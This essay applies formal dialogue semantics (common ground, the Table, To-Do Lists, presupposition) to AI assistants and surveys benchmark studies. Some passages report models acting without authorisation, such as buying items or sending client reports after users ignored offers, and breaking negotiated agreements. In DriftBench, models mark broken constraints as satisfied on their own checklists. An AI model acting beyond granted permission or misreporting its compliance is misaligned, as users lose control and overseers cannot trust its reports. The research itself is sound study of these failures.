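After the user accepts, v leaves the assistant's list, which holds only commitments the two don't share, but the assistant is still committed to it. After the denial, the only projected common ground is inconsistent, which Farkas and Bruce call a crisis. One of the two has to retract, or they can agree to disagree. If they agree to disagree, each keeps their own commitment and neither claim becomes common ground. Answering "no" to a question causes no crisis, because the person who asked hasn't committed to anything. Romanian marks this difference with the particle "ba", which speakers can use to contradict a positive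 assertion but not to answer "no" to a positive question.

When the user ignores the claim, v stays in the projected set, since acceptance is the default response in this model. But the projected set only describes where the conversation is heading. The common ground is still cg, and the claim is still on the Table underneath the question about candles. Stalnaker's original, looser formulation let an assertion into the common ground as long as nobody objected, so saying nothing about the claim would have been enough.

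The model covers assertions and yes-no questions, and needs a small extension to cover offers. Suppose the assistant writes, "From now on I'll order the ingredients as soon as a menu is ready." It has vouched for its willingness, but the arrangement needs the user's consent, so the user can decline without anyone having to retract anything. If the user asks about candles instead, the offer stays on the Table and the assistant has no permission to order.

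### What counts as accepting

Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed a theory of grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises it as a cycle in which one person presents something and the other accepts it. People ordinarily look for positive evidence of acceptance, such as an acknowledgement or a relevant next turn, and how much they need depends on what they are doing. In one experiment the paper describes, participants planning the layout of a bank seem to have required mutual agreement on solutions, but to have let arguments for them pass unless somebody clearly objected. So silence may be enough to accept a passing remark, but permission to spend the user's money is more like a solution and probably needs mutual agreement.

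Even an "OK" can be unclear. Venant and Asher (2015), in *OK or not OK?*, discuss a witness who says that he had no account at a certain bank. The questioner answers "OK. So you're saying that you did not have a bank account", which acknowledges the witness's claim without agreeing that it's true. If an "OK" shows only that the hearer has registered the speaker's commitment, a regress follows, because the speaker has yet to register the "OK", and so on without end. If an "OK" instead creates a shared commitment immediately, it could bind people to things they never agreed to. Someone who says "I don't want to go to the meeting" would be bound to go if the reply were "OK, thank you very much for agreeing to go to the meeting".

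Clark's solution is that people continuously exchange unspoken signals while they talk. A text chat has no such signals, although both sides can reread the same transcript. Venant and Asher treat instant shared commitment as an idealisation of an infinite series of acknowledgements. They think a theory needs this idealisation because otherwise people could later deny their commitments without contradicting themselves.

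People also agree without saying "yes" or "OK". Lascarides and Asher (2008), in *Agreement and Disputes in Dialogue*, give this example:

- A: "The room went dark. Max turned out the light."
- B: "And John drew the blinds."

Suppose A says that the room went dark because Max turned out the light, and B adds that John drew the blinds. B's sentence continues A's explanation, so B has accepted that the room went dark and that Max turned out the light. An earlier version of the theory counted everything that nobody had denied as agreed, so A would also agree that John drew the blinds. Under the stricter definition that replaced it, the participants agree on φ if and only if each participant's public commitments entail φ. A hasn't said anything that entails the claim about the blinds, so that claim isn't agreed yet.

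This explains why people sometimes seem to consent without saying yes. If the user answers the offer to order ingredients with "Get some oat milk too", the reply makes sense only if the assistant is going to order, whereas "Do I need candles?" makes sense whether or not it does. People can also accept part of what was said while asking for clarification. In a game where one player describes a coloured patch and the other has to find it, the second player might answer "the very dull red" with "lighter or darker?" Khalid, Alikhani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Discourse Coherence, Reference Grounding and Goal Oriented Dialogue* that the second player thereby accepts that the description fits and is only asking for more detail.

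Explicit agreement can be narrower than the proposal. When B says that John is a bad speaker because he's hard to understand, and A replies "I agree he's hard to understand", A seems to endorse only the reason B gave. Similarly, a user who accepts an arrangement for one purpose hasn't accepted it for others.

This account predicts that an assistant should not treat an ignored proposal as agreed. It should act differently after an accepted offer than after an ignored one. It should also act the same after an ignored offer as it would if it had never made the offer, since the arrangement is not in the common ground in either case.

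### Offers that the user ignored

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested both parts directly, although they start from Clark's theory and not from the Table. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one, the user mentions an invitation, and the assistant offers to accept invitations from then on whenever the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions:

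- Accepted: "Perfect, make that the default going forward."
- Ignored: "How do I get grass stains out of jeans?"
- Scoped: the user accepts, but only for friends from a painting class.
- Revised: the user accepts and later tells the assistant to ask before replying.
- Absent: the assistant never makes the offer.

Several months later, the user mentions that Kevin from work has invited them to birthday drinks and that their calendar is free. The assistant should accept the invitation in the first version and ask the user in the others. The researchers built the scenarios into 50 histories, each with 18 sessions over two to five months, producing 800 test cases. Another 274 cases tested events within the agreed scope, such as an invitation from a painting-class friend.

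The version with an ignored offer closely fits the theory of implicit agreement. Its replies had to avoid words like "also" and "while you're at it", because building on a proposal would count as accepting it. Two people also made the decisions for 41 of the scenarios. They carried out the action directly 83 percentage points more often after acceptance than after an ignored offer, so people make this distinction.

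Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash, all small and cheap by late 2026 standards. The models had either the full history or one of four memory systems, which store selected information and retrieve it later. "Sensitivity" is the share of matched pairs in which the model acted after acceptance and asked after the ignored offer. "Selectivity" is the share in which it acted within the agreed scope and asked outside it. The last three columns show where the errors arose.

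| What the model had | Sensitivity | Selectivity | User's response lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Available, but the model still acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.03–0.14 | 0.05–0.43 | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.03–0.23 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| MemOS | 0.03–0.23 | 0.13–0.38 | 12% | 24% | 47% |
| LangMem | 0.06–0.23 | 0.12–0.32 | 46% | 0% | 31% |

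(The remaining errors were wrong actions without usable evidence, or cases that the researchers couldn't classify.)

A model that ignores the user's response and acts with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. No model scored above 0.25 with the full history or any memory system, so the sensitivity scores are no evidence that the models noticed whether the user had accepted.

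With the full history, the four models were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an arrangement they had proposed and the user had ignored than one they had never proposed (the absent version). The second part of the prediction clearly fails, since merely proposing an arrangement seems to make the models more likely to carry it out.

The memory systems lose the distinction in different ways. LangMem often loses it when writing the memory. In one case, the assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, the user asked when their passport expired, and LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". All four models then bought one without asking. A-Mem usually stored the exchange well enough to recover the user's response, but never retrieved it in a form that preserved the distinction. A short acceptance like "Perfect, make that the default" doesn't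 mention invitations, so a search for invitations is likely to miss it. Even with the full history, the models mostly acted wrongly. In one case, the assistant had offered to send market reports to clients without approval, and the user had replied with a question about basketball. When the next report was ready, all four models sent it.

Chen and colleagues also directly gave the models the content of the assistant's proposals, then added whether the user had accepted each one, and finally added a policy on how to act in each case.

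| What the model received | Qwen: sensitivity | Qwen: selectivity | DeepSeek: sensitivity | DeepSeek: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Content and status | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Content, status and policy | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Content without status can do harm. Adding only content to Qwen's memories in Mem0 raised the share of ignored proposals it carried out from 26% to 53%. Adding status as well brought this down to 29%. The policy helped less than one might expect. DeepSeek carried out fewer ignored proposals, but its sensitivity fell, so it must have become more hesitant about accepted ones too. Gemini's sensitivity stayed near zero even when it was given the status. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.73 when it had the status, but only from 0.06 to 0.16 when it had the full history instead.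 Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in extracting the status from the conversation, which is what a conversational record is supposed to do.

The researchers found the same problem in two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which manage their own memories. When these assistants stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time. OpenJarvis kept the restriction for at most 11% of the scoped proposals it stored. Turning memory on made both assistants more willing to carry out accepted proposals, but it also made them more willing to carry out ignored ones.

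### Writing the status down

Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy, the Grounding Layer, is close to an explicit version of the Table. After each session, a model updates a ledger that lists every arrangement, who proposed it, its scope, the supporting dialogue, and whether it is confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. Pending proposals are those still on the Table. Before any action with consequences, a gate checks the ledger and blocks the action if the user hasn't authorised it. Another check searches the original dialogue for anything the ledger missed.

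Sensitivity rose in all ten combinations of model and memory. With the full history, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49, and the share of unauthorised actions fell from about half to about one in eight. The models acted appropriately in 81–85% of the 800 cases.

The ledger's contribution to this is less certain. The researchers compared the full system with one that made the same checks against the original dialogue instead of a ledger. With MemOS as the memory, the ledger raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.44. For Qwen the difference was small and not statistically significant (0.36 and 0.41). Qwen apparently benefited mainly from having to stop and check before acting.

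The benchmark's users either accept clearly or don't respond at all, but real users are often less clear. In a sample of 395 proposals from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, users explicitly accepted only 7%, built on 41% without saying yes, and ignored 24%. Chen and colleagues therefore rewrote 40 acceptances as implicit ones. For example, they changed the reply to an offer to register the user for in-person sessions from "Yes, exactly. Always do that for me" to "Email me the schedule and the address."

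DeepSeek later carried out the arrangement in 43% of cases after explicit acceptance, 31% after implicit acceptance and 31% after no response. If agreement is defined as shared commitments, implicit acceptance should count for more than no response, at least for the sessions under discussion. But it is unclear whether implicit acceptance also covers all future sessions, so asking again may well be right.

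### When two models negotiate

In the benchmark, the models had to recognise an agreement with a user, whereas in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), models reached agreements with each other. Two models share a stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular combinations. Each sends up to five messages, then they decide separately what to buy. If together they ask for more of a resource than there is, both get nothing. Each game has four rounds, and pairs drawn from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games.

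The researchers used only problems that each model could solve alone, on the first attempt, when it saw both sides' projects. Exchanging messages helped, but pairs still often missed the best joint result. With messages, they reached it in 70% of rounds when the two sides' goals were fully compatible and in 33% when the goals conflicted most, compared with 40% and 8% without messages.

Part of the trouble was that the models settled too early. When a model told its partner what to take, it typically did so in the first message, before either side had explained its projects. In first rounds, partners followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly, and the result was suboptimal almost as often as optimal. After rounds that went through but could have gone better, pairs repeated the same purchases 29% of the time. These are poor decisions, but they don't conflict with the theory of the Table,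 which covers how a proposal becomes an agreement but not whether anyone should accept it.

Abandoned agreements are more relevant, because a division becomes common ground once both sides accept it, and their purchases should then follow it. A language model that labelled the transcripts found abandoned agreements in 17% of all rounds and in 42% of the rounds in which the pair asked for too much, though its labels agreed only moderately with human ones. In some transcripts, the model that had proposed a division worked out its purchase from scratch in its private reasoning, without mentioning its proposal. In others, it found a more profitable purchase and chose that instead.

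Yao and colleagues suggest that the models fail to connect the resources with their own earlier statements about them. That explanation fits the first kind of case. The second looks more like breaking an agreement than losing track of it, though the study can't cleanly separate the two.

Missing information explains only some of the failures. When the researchers showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini both sides' projects from the start, the pair asked for too much in 8% of rounds instead of 12%. But they abandoned agreements about as often as before (14% and 15%) and became twice as likely to repeat a poor division. The study included no human pairs, so it doesn't show how often people would do the same.

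### What slips in as a presupposition

Some content, such as a presupposition, never goes on the Table. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted. "Theo stopped smoking" presupposes that Theo used to smoke, and so does the question "Did Theo stop smoking?" A hearer who answers "yes" or "no" leaves the presupposition unchallenged. To challenge it, the hearer has to interrupt the conversation and say that Theo never smoked.

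In update terms, a sentence φ that presupposes p needs a context that already includes p. If the context c doesn't include p, a cooperative hearer can add it first, so the result is c[p][φ] instead of c[φ]. This is called accommodation, and it is how hearers come to accept that Pedro has a sister when someone mentions "Pedro's sister". Accommodation depends on how plausible p is. A stranger who hears "I have to take my dog to the vet" will readily accept that the speaker has a dog, but "I have to take my penguin to the vet" will probably raise questions.

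A speaker can't use a presupposition to settle an open dispute. Farkas and Bruce note that if two people have agreed to disagree about whether Sam is home, neither can properly say "Since Sam is home, the children are not alone". "Since" presupposes the clause that follows it, and their common ground doesn't include the claim that Sam is home.

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tests whether models challenge plainly false presuppositions. Its 1,104 questions, written in German, are about politicians doing things at another party's conference, such as giving a speech or performing a magic show. One asks whether the audience applauded when a left-wing politician stopped her magic show at a far-right party's conference. Each model answered every question three times.

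| Model | Rejected the presupposition | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

GPT-4o accepted 18% of the presuppositions about typical conference activities, like speeches, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that hearers accommodate plausible content more readily. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Sieker and colleagues had no human answers to compare them with. They only expected that people would reject such claims.

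Hearers sometimes accommodate more than several formal theories predict when they interpret conditional sentences. On these theories, "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" should presuppose only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. People normally conclude that he has a wife whether or not he hates sonnets. Semanticists call this mismatch the proviso problem. One explanation is that hearers consider whether the "if" clause makes the presupposition more likely. Being a scuba diver makes it more likely that John has a wetsuit, so "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" may presuppose only that he has one if he dives. Hating sonnets has nothing to do with having a wife, so hearers accept that Theo has one without attaching the condition.

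In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026), Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues asked four small models whether such conclusions follow. Two of them, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, gave the human answer to every original item and never gave the theory's answer. People judged that the conclusion follows in all of these items, which weakens this evidence, because a model that always gives that answer would get a perfect score.

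Tests with altered items showed something like this. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again" doesn't imply that Nadia has seen Star Wars, but after training on similar sentences, each of the four models got fewer than 4% of such items with "again" right. They seem to have reacted to the trigger's position rather than its content.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared larger models with 120 people, who rated from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposed fact was. People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", especially when the fact was improbable to begin with. GPT-5 gave higher ratings when the clause was irrelevant, averaging 6.5 compared with 5.8 for relevant clauses on items without added context. Its item-by-item ratings did not correlate significantly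 with people's.

The explanation above predicts that an irrelevant clause should make hearers accept the presupposition outright, and GPT-5's averages roughly match this. The people may have been reacting to how odd the sentences were. As with the donkey sentences, a model can fit a theory without matching human judgements.

None of these three studies tests a presupposed agreement. Suppose a customer writes to an airline's chatbot, "Since you agreed to refund my ticket, when will I get the money?" The formal account predicts that the chatbot should answer the question if it did agree earlier in the transcript. If the customer asked for a refund and the chatbot only replied that it would look up the fare rules, the request is still on the Table, and the chatbot should say that they haven't agreed on a refund. Giving a date would accommodate the agreement, and the customer would have obtained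 it by presupposing it, like the person who says thank you for consent that nobody gave.

This presupposition, unlike a claim about a stranger's dog, is about the conversation itself, so a model with the full transcript can check it instead of taking the customer's word. The models' record with ignored offers suggests that they might take the customer's word anyway. An experimenter could test this by adding the same "since you agreed" question to conversation histories in which the chatbot had accepted the request, declined it, left it open or never received it.

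The right response also depends on whose consent is missing. Suppose an assistant offers to order ingredients and its user ignores the offer, but later says, "Since you agreed to order the ingredients, go ahead." They had no earlier agreement, but the user has now clearly given permission, so the assistant can correct the mistake and place the order.

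## How long a model keeps to a user's constraints

A user who tells an assistant to place an order or to leave nuts out of a menu is giving an instruction, which can't be true or false. *Russian Imperfective Imperatives* illustrates this with an example in which A says "Open the window!" and B can't answer "That's false!" An assertion changes the record by removing the worlds where it is false, but an instruction has no such worlds to remove. If the user says "Use no nuts" and the assistant then puts almond cake on the menu, the assistant has disobeyed. If "Use no nuts" were a claim that the menu will contain no nuts, the cake would instead make the user wrong.

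### The To-Do List

Portner proposed in 2004 that imperatives change a separate part of the record. Starr (2020), in *A preference semantics for imperatives*, sets out this theory before criticising it. An ordinary declarative sentence expresses a proposition, while an imperative expresses a property, such as using no nuts. Two rules determine what happens next:

- If a speaker utters a sentence that expresses a proposition, the proposition goes into the common ground.
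- If a speaker utters a sentence that expresses a property, the property goes on the addressee's To-Do List.

The list ranks the worlds in the context set. World A ranks above world B if the addressee does every listed item in A that they do in B, plus at least one more listed item. Addressees count as rational and cooperative to the extent that they try to bring about the highest-ranked worlds.

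Suppose the assistant's list contains "use no nuts" and "stay under 100 euros". A nut-free menu for 90 euros ranks highest, and a menu with nuts for 140 euros ranks lowest. A nut-free menu for 140 euros and a menu with nuts for 90 euros both fall in between, and neither ranks above the other, so an assistant that can't meet both constraints has no basis in the list for choosing between them. This is clearly wrong if a guest has a nut allergy, so a realistic record would also have to store which constraint matters more.

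Starr argues that the list can't handle more complicated instructions. When a parent says "Take out the trash or wash the dishes!", a later version of Portner's theory puts both chores on the list, on the assumption that the child will have to drop one. But the chores don't exclude each other, so the theory wrongly predicts that the child must do both. Conditional instructions are also difficult. Charlow discusses "If the temperature drops, shut the window!" in *Restricting and embedding imperatives*. Users give chat assistants similar instructions, such as "If a dish contains dairy, mark it." According to Starr, Charlow's solution is to keep a separate list for each set of circumstances.

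Contradictory orders are a third problem. If a sergeant says "Clean that latrine!" and then "Don't clean that latrine!", both orders go on the list, and no world ranks above any other. The same is true when the list is empty, as it is at the start of many perfectly normal conversations, so the ranking doesn't show what is wrong with the sergeant's orders.

### Preferences instead of a list

In Starr's theory, an imperative directly changes which alternatives the participants prefer for the purposes of the conversation. "Use no nuts" makes nut-free menus preferable to the others. An "or" sentence, such as "Empty the trash or do the dishes," creates two versions of the context, one for each option. If the child given this order finds that a brother has already emptied the trash, only the version with the dishes survives, so the new information changes what the child must do. Contradictory orders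 produce preferences that nobody could satisfy, which explains why they are odd.

Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, also use preferences, but treat them as the speaker's. People often want incompatible things, and must settle on a consistent set of "effective" preferences before they act. An imperative with content *p* publicly commits the speaker to act as though *p* were one of their highest effective preferences. This also covers "Get well soon!", which isn't an order. The addressee has an obligation only if the context supplies one, for example because the speaker has authority over them. On their account, imperatives have truth values, but uttering an imperative makes it true. This is why "You're lying, you don't want me to give you one" is a strange reply to "Give me an aspirin!"

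"No nuts" is therefore on the assistant's list in Portner's theory and among the user's commitments in Condoravdi and Lauer's. A promise would go on the speaker's own list in Portner's theory. The theories differ most clearly when instructions conflict. Portner's rule adds the new instruction to the old one. In Condoravdi and Lauer's theory, a speaker's highest effective preferences must be compatible, so the new instruction must revise the old one, however old it is. For example, a parent who says "Stay inside all day!" and later "Okay, go outside and play in the afternoon!" has changed the first order so that it no longer covers the afternoon.

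### What should end a constraint

When the user says "Use no nuts," the instruction goes on the assistant's To-Do List. Later assertions change the common ground and later questions go on the Table, but neither changes the list. A later instruction that is compatible with the first is added alongside it. The no-nuts instruction therefore stays on the list however many of these updates follow. The preference theories give the same result, because none of these utterances changes the user's preference for nut-free menus.

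A constraint should therefore stay in force until the user withdraws it, the user gives an instruction that conflicts with it, or its scope ends. The number of turns since it was given should not matter, nor should a change of topic. If a model keeps such a record, its persistence (the share of constraints still in force that a reply obeys) should be as high after fifty turns as after one. Some constraints are hard to meet even in the first reply, so an experimenter has to compare later replies with that one rather than with 100%.

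A constraint's scope isn't always clear. "No nuts" was presumably meant for this dinner. If the user later asks for an office birthday cake, none of the theories determines whether the assistant may use almonds. "From now on, always answer in at most five sentences" is a better test because it clearly applies to later topics.

### Fifty turns with the same constraint

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction directly, though they did not set out to test a semantic theory. They took constraints from real chatbot conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed any that models usually satisfied without being told to. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a user with a particular job and lifestyle asks a series of everyday questions. A language model judged whether each reply satisfied every constraint in force. On test answers,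 this judge was right about 94% of the time.

The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns, on average for 11 models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Constraints | Average drop | Drop for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, all given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
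| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The paper's headline figures (over 11% for one constraint and over 40% for several) seem to be for the best model. Either way, the prediction fails, because replies met the same constraint less often as the conversation went on.

The larger drops for several constraints are harder to interpret. A reply counts as correct only if it satisfies all of them, which is a stricter test than whether each one persists. Suppose a model obeys any single constraint 90% of the time at first and 65% of the time at the end. If it obeyed three constraints independently at those rates, it would satisfy all three 73% of the time at first and only 27% at the end. So a larger drop doesn't show that constraints interfere with each other. The third row also compares a first turn with one constraint to a last turn with three.

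A fairer comparison holds the number of constraints in force constant. Accuracy was lower after the user added a third constraint than in conversations where the user gave all three at the start. In the theories, compatible instructions produce the same record whether they come in one message or several, so this result contradicts a second prediction.

Canaverde and colleagues also ran conversations in which a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long transcript therefore doesn't prevent a model from obeying a constraint the user has just given. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn.

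Some of the decline may have occurred simply because the constraint was no longer in the model's input. When a conversation became too long for a model, the program dropped the earliest messages, which could have included the constraint. This can't explain the 27% drop in the mixed conversations, where the user had given every active constraint within the previous 15 turns. However, later turns in those conversations could have more constraints in force than the first turn, which may have contributed to the drop.

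### Changing the subject

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tests whether models keep to a five-sentence limit on answers. The user sets the limit at the start, talks about unrelated things for several turns, and then asks for something that invites a long answer, such as an explanation of the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. In the control version, the user gives the limit and a request of this kind in the same message.

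| Model | Kept to five sentences: one message | After other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 24% |

Four other small models also did worse after a change of topic. The instruction to cover "the entire rise and fall" does not seem to conflict with the limit and so revise it. A summary can cover the whole period in five sentences, and most of the models kept to the limit when they received both instructions together.

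Accuracy didn't fall consistently as conversations got longer. It was 40% with five turns, 15% with eight and 25% with eleven. Myung concludes that competing demands and distractions matter more than length. The same models were much better at working out the final details of a restaurant booking after the user had changed their mind or chatted about something else. They gave the right date, time and number of people in 92% of long conversations, compared with 98% of single messages. Reporting a booking's final details from a transcript seems to be much easier than following a rule that nobody has mentioned for a while.

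*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, a benchmark that keeps a separate set of constraints for each topic. A simulated user adds, changes and removes constraints, moves to new topics and returns to old ones, and ends the conversation after three failed replies in a row. GPT-5 did best of ten models. Its conversations lasted 19 turns on average, with 14 replies that satisfied every constraint. Llama 4 Maverick's conversations lasted about 8 turns, with 4 such replies.

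After a failed reply, even GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time. This rate is low partly because every conversation in the test ends with three failures, but the failures also cluster. GPT-5 satisfied all its constraints on 73% of turns, so if turns were independent, three failures in a row would have taken about 68 turns on average instead of 19. A model could fail repeatedly because it has lost track of a constraint or because the user has set one it can't meet and doesn't withdraw it. Models did best at including or avoiding particular content, and worst at requirements that involved keeping track of individual words or characters.

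Jia and colleagues also found that many conversations ended around turns 4–5 and 11–12, which they interpret as points where the models could no longer handle the accumulated complexity. The endings around turns 4–5 are weak evidence for this because they must include models that failed from the start, since no conversation can end before the third failure.

### One request in several messages

A user may also reveal a single request bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split each of a set of programming, mathematics and writing tasks into short messages. One task is to work out how much profit Josh made on a house. In the split version, the user first says that Josh sold his home, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the increase in value in separate messages. The assistant can reply after each message.

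Dynamic semantics predicts that splitting a user's constraints across several turns shouldn't affect the final answer. If the sentences contain no words like "might", updating a context c with three of them in sequence, written c[φ₁][φ₂][φ₃], gives the same information as updating it once with all three. As well as sending models short messages over several turns, Laban and colleagues gave them the same messages as a list in a single turn, which is the right control for testing this prediction.

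Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, models scored 95% as high when the request was reworded as a list as they did on the original. Splitting the request over several turns lowered scores by 39% on average, even though the models could answer after every message and received credit for their best attempt. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting it over just two messages caused a large drop. The prediction therefore fails, since rewording explains little of the effect.

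The models became less consistent as well as worse at the tasks, and the same model could do well in one conversation and badly in another with the same request. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" identifies four causes of models' worse performance when a user's instructions are spread over several messages. Models try to answer before they have all the information, and fill the gaps with assumptions. They base later answers on earlier wrong ones. They give more weight to the first and last messages than to those in the middle. They also write long replies, which introduce more assumptions. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the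 other models, and their replies were a third longer.

Only neglecting the middle messages looks like losing something the user has said. Relying on an earlier answer is the opposite problem, because the record contains too much. Suppose the assistant assumes that Josh spent nothing on repairs and calculates a profit. If the user replies only with the cost of the repairs, they haven't accepted the calculation, so it should still be on the Table. A model that keeps relying on the calculation makes much the same mistake as the assistants that carried out offers their users had ignored.

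Reminders raised scores, but not to the level reached when the user gave every requirement in a single message. In one version, the user repeated all the earlier messages every time, and Laban and colleagues put the benefit at 15–20%. In another, a final message told the model that its answers had been wrong and listed every requirement again. Because the model then had the complete request, the main remaining explanation for the gap is the failed attempts earlier in the transcript. Laban and colleagues advise users to put everything into one message and start a new conversation.

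### Restating a constraint while breaking it

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, asked models to restate the constraints they were breaking, which none of the experiments above did. The benchmark, DriftBench, contains 38 briefs for research proposals, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a limit on resources, and a few forbidden moves. In the main condition, the user spends several turns asking for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, the model is asked to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, so that its answer can't serve as a reminder in the original.

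Kruthof analysed 2,116 runs with seven models. The models restated the brief accurately in every run where the output limit didn't cut their answers short. The "knows but violates" rate is the share of runs in which a model restated the brief correctly but its final proposal stretched or broke at least one constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the proposals.

| Model | "Knows but violates", judged by Opus | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Share of constraints stretched or broken (Opus) | Effect of pressure on adherence, on a scale of 0–4 (Opus) |
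|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 42% | 3.9% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16% | 68% | 2.9% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 80% | 2.6% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 96% | 7.0% | −0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 99% | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76% | 96% | 7.6% | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 96% | 15.2% | −0.70 |

A single stretched constraint is enough for a run to count in the first two columns, which makes the figures look alarming. Opus marked 91% of the failures as constraints that the model had stretched rather than clearly broken. Measured by individual constraint, persistence was between 85% and 97%. The last column compares the final proposals with ones that the models wrote in a single turn. GPT-5.4 hardly changed under pressure, so the pressure probably didn't cause most of its failures.

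Opus was also too lenient as a judge. In 78 runs, it marked 26 of 486 constraints as stretched or broken, while human raters marked 61. In a slightly larger set, the share of runs with a clear violation rose from 8% for single-turn proposals to 37% under pressure. Violations do occur, but at lower rates than the headline figures.

The type of constraint mattered too. Models violated 2.5% of prohibitions but 19.8% of resource limits. In the dinner conversation, a model would probably keep to the ban on nuts more reliably than to the budget.

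All seven models made their proposals more complex, despite instructions to prefer minimal complexity. Under Condoravdi and Lauer's theory, this might be excusable, because the request "Add one more component" conflicts with the instruction to keep things simple and may therefore revise it. Exceeding a budget isn't excusable in this way, since a model can usually add a component and cut an expense. If it can't, it should say so and ask which instruction takes priority. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which five commercial models stretched or broke a constraint, and the models openly renegotiated the constraint in only two.

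The models were told to end with a checklist of the constraints, but none flagged any of the 282 failures. In 229 of the failures, the broken constraint was on the checklist, and in 223 of those the model marked it as satisfied. So the models could restate the constraints, but they failed to follow them or to judge their own proposals by them.

Portner's theory precisely describes the gap between restating a constraint and following it. If a model can restate "no nuts", the common ground may well contain the fact that the user asked for no nuts. But "use no nuts" is on the To-Do List only if it affects how the model ranks its options. A model that repeats the constraint and then suggests almond cake has recorded the request as a fact about the conversation but not as something to do.

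### Has the model lost the constraint?

In all these failures, the model may have lost the constraint, or it may still have it but not follow it in the reply. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If the model has lost the constraint | If the constraint doesn't govern the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model restate it? | No | Yes |
| When does it stop obeying? | Gradually, as the constraint gets further away | When something competes with the constraint |
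| Does a reminder help? | Yes | Not much |

The restatements in DriftBench support the second reading less strongly than they seem to, because the brief was still in the transcript and the models only had to copy it. Kruthof acknowledges that the restatements show the constraints were available on request, but not how much weight they had while the model was writing. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, found a similar gap in an older model, GPT-4o, which could usually repeat an earlier instruction almost word for word but did worse on several tasks that depended on earlier instructions as conversations grew longer. Han also found that when Llama 3.2 revealed private information, it paid little attention to the instruction to keep that information secret. A constraint can thus be in the transcript but have so little influence on the reply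 that the model has, in practice, nearly lost it.

The timing is more informative. Kruthof scored every turn for two of the models. With Gemini Flash-Lite, the share of proposals that stretched or broke a constraint rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, when the pressure began, and then only to 87% by turn 5. The second reading predicts this jump at turn 2. Distance can't explain it, because the brief was only one turn further back than at turn 1, and the share didn't jump when the user just wrote "Continue."

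In Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, nobody pressed the models to break a constraint, yet accuracy kept falling. It recovered whenever the user set a new constraint. This fits the first reading better, but the model may also be imitating its own earlier replies, since once one reply breaks the constraint, the transcript contains an example of breaking it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the earlier failures with correct replies and leaving the constraint where it was.

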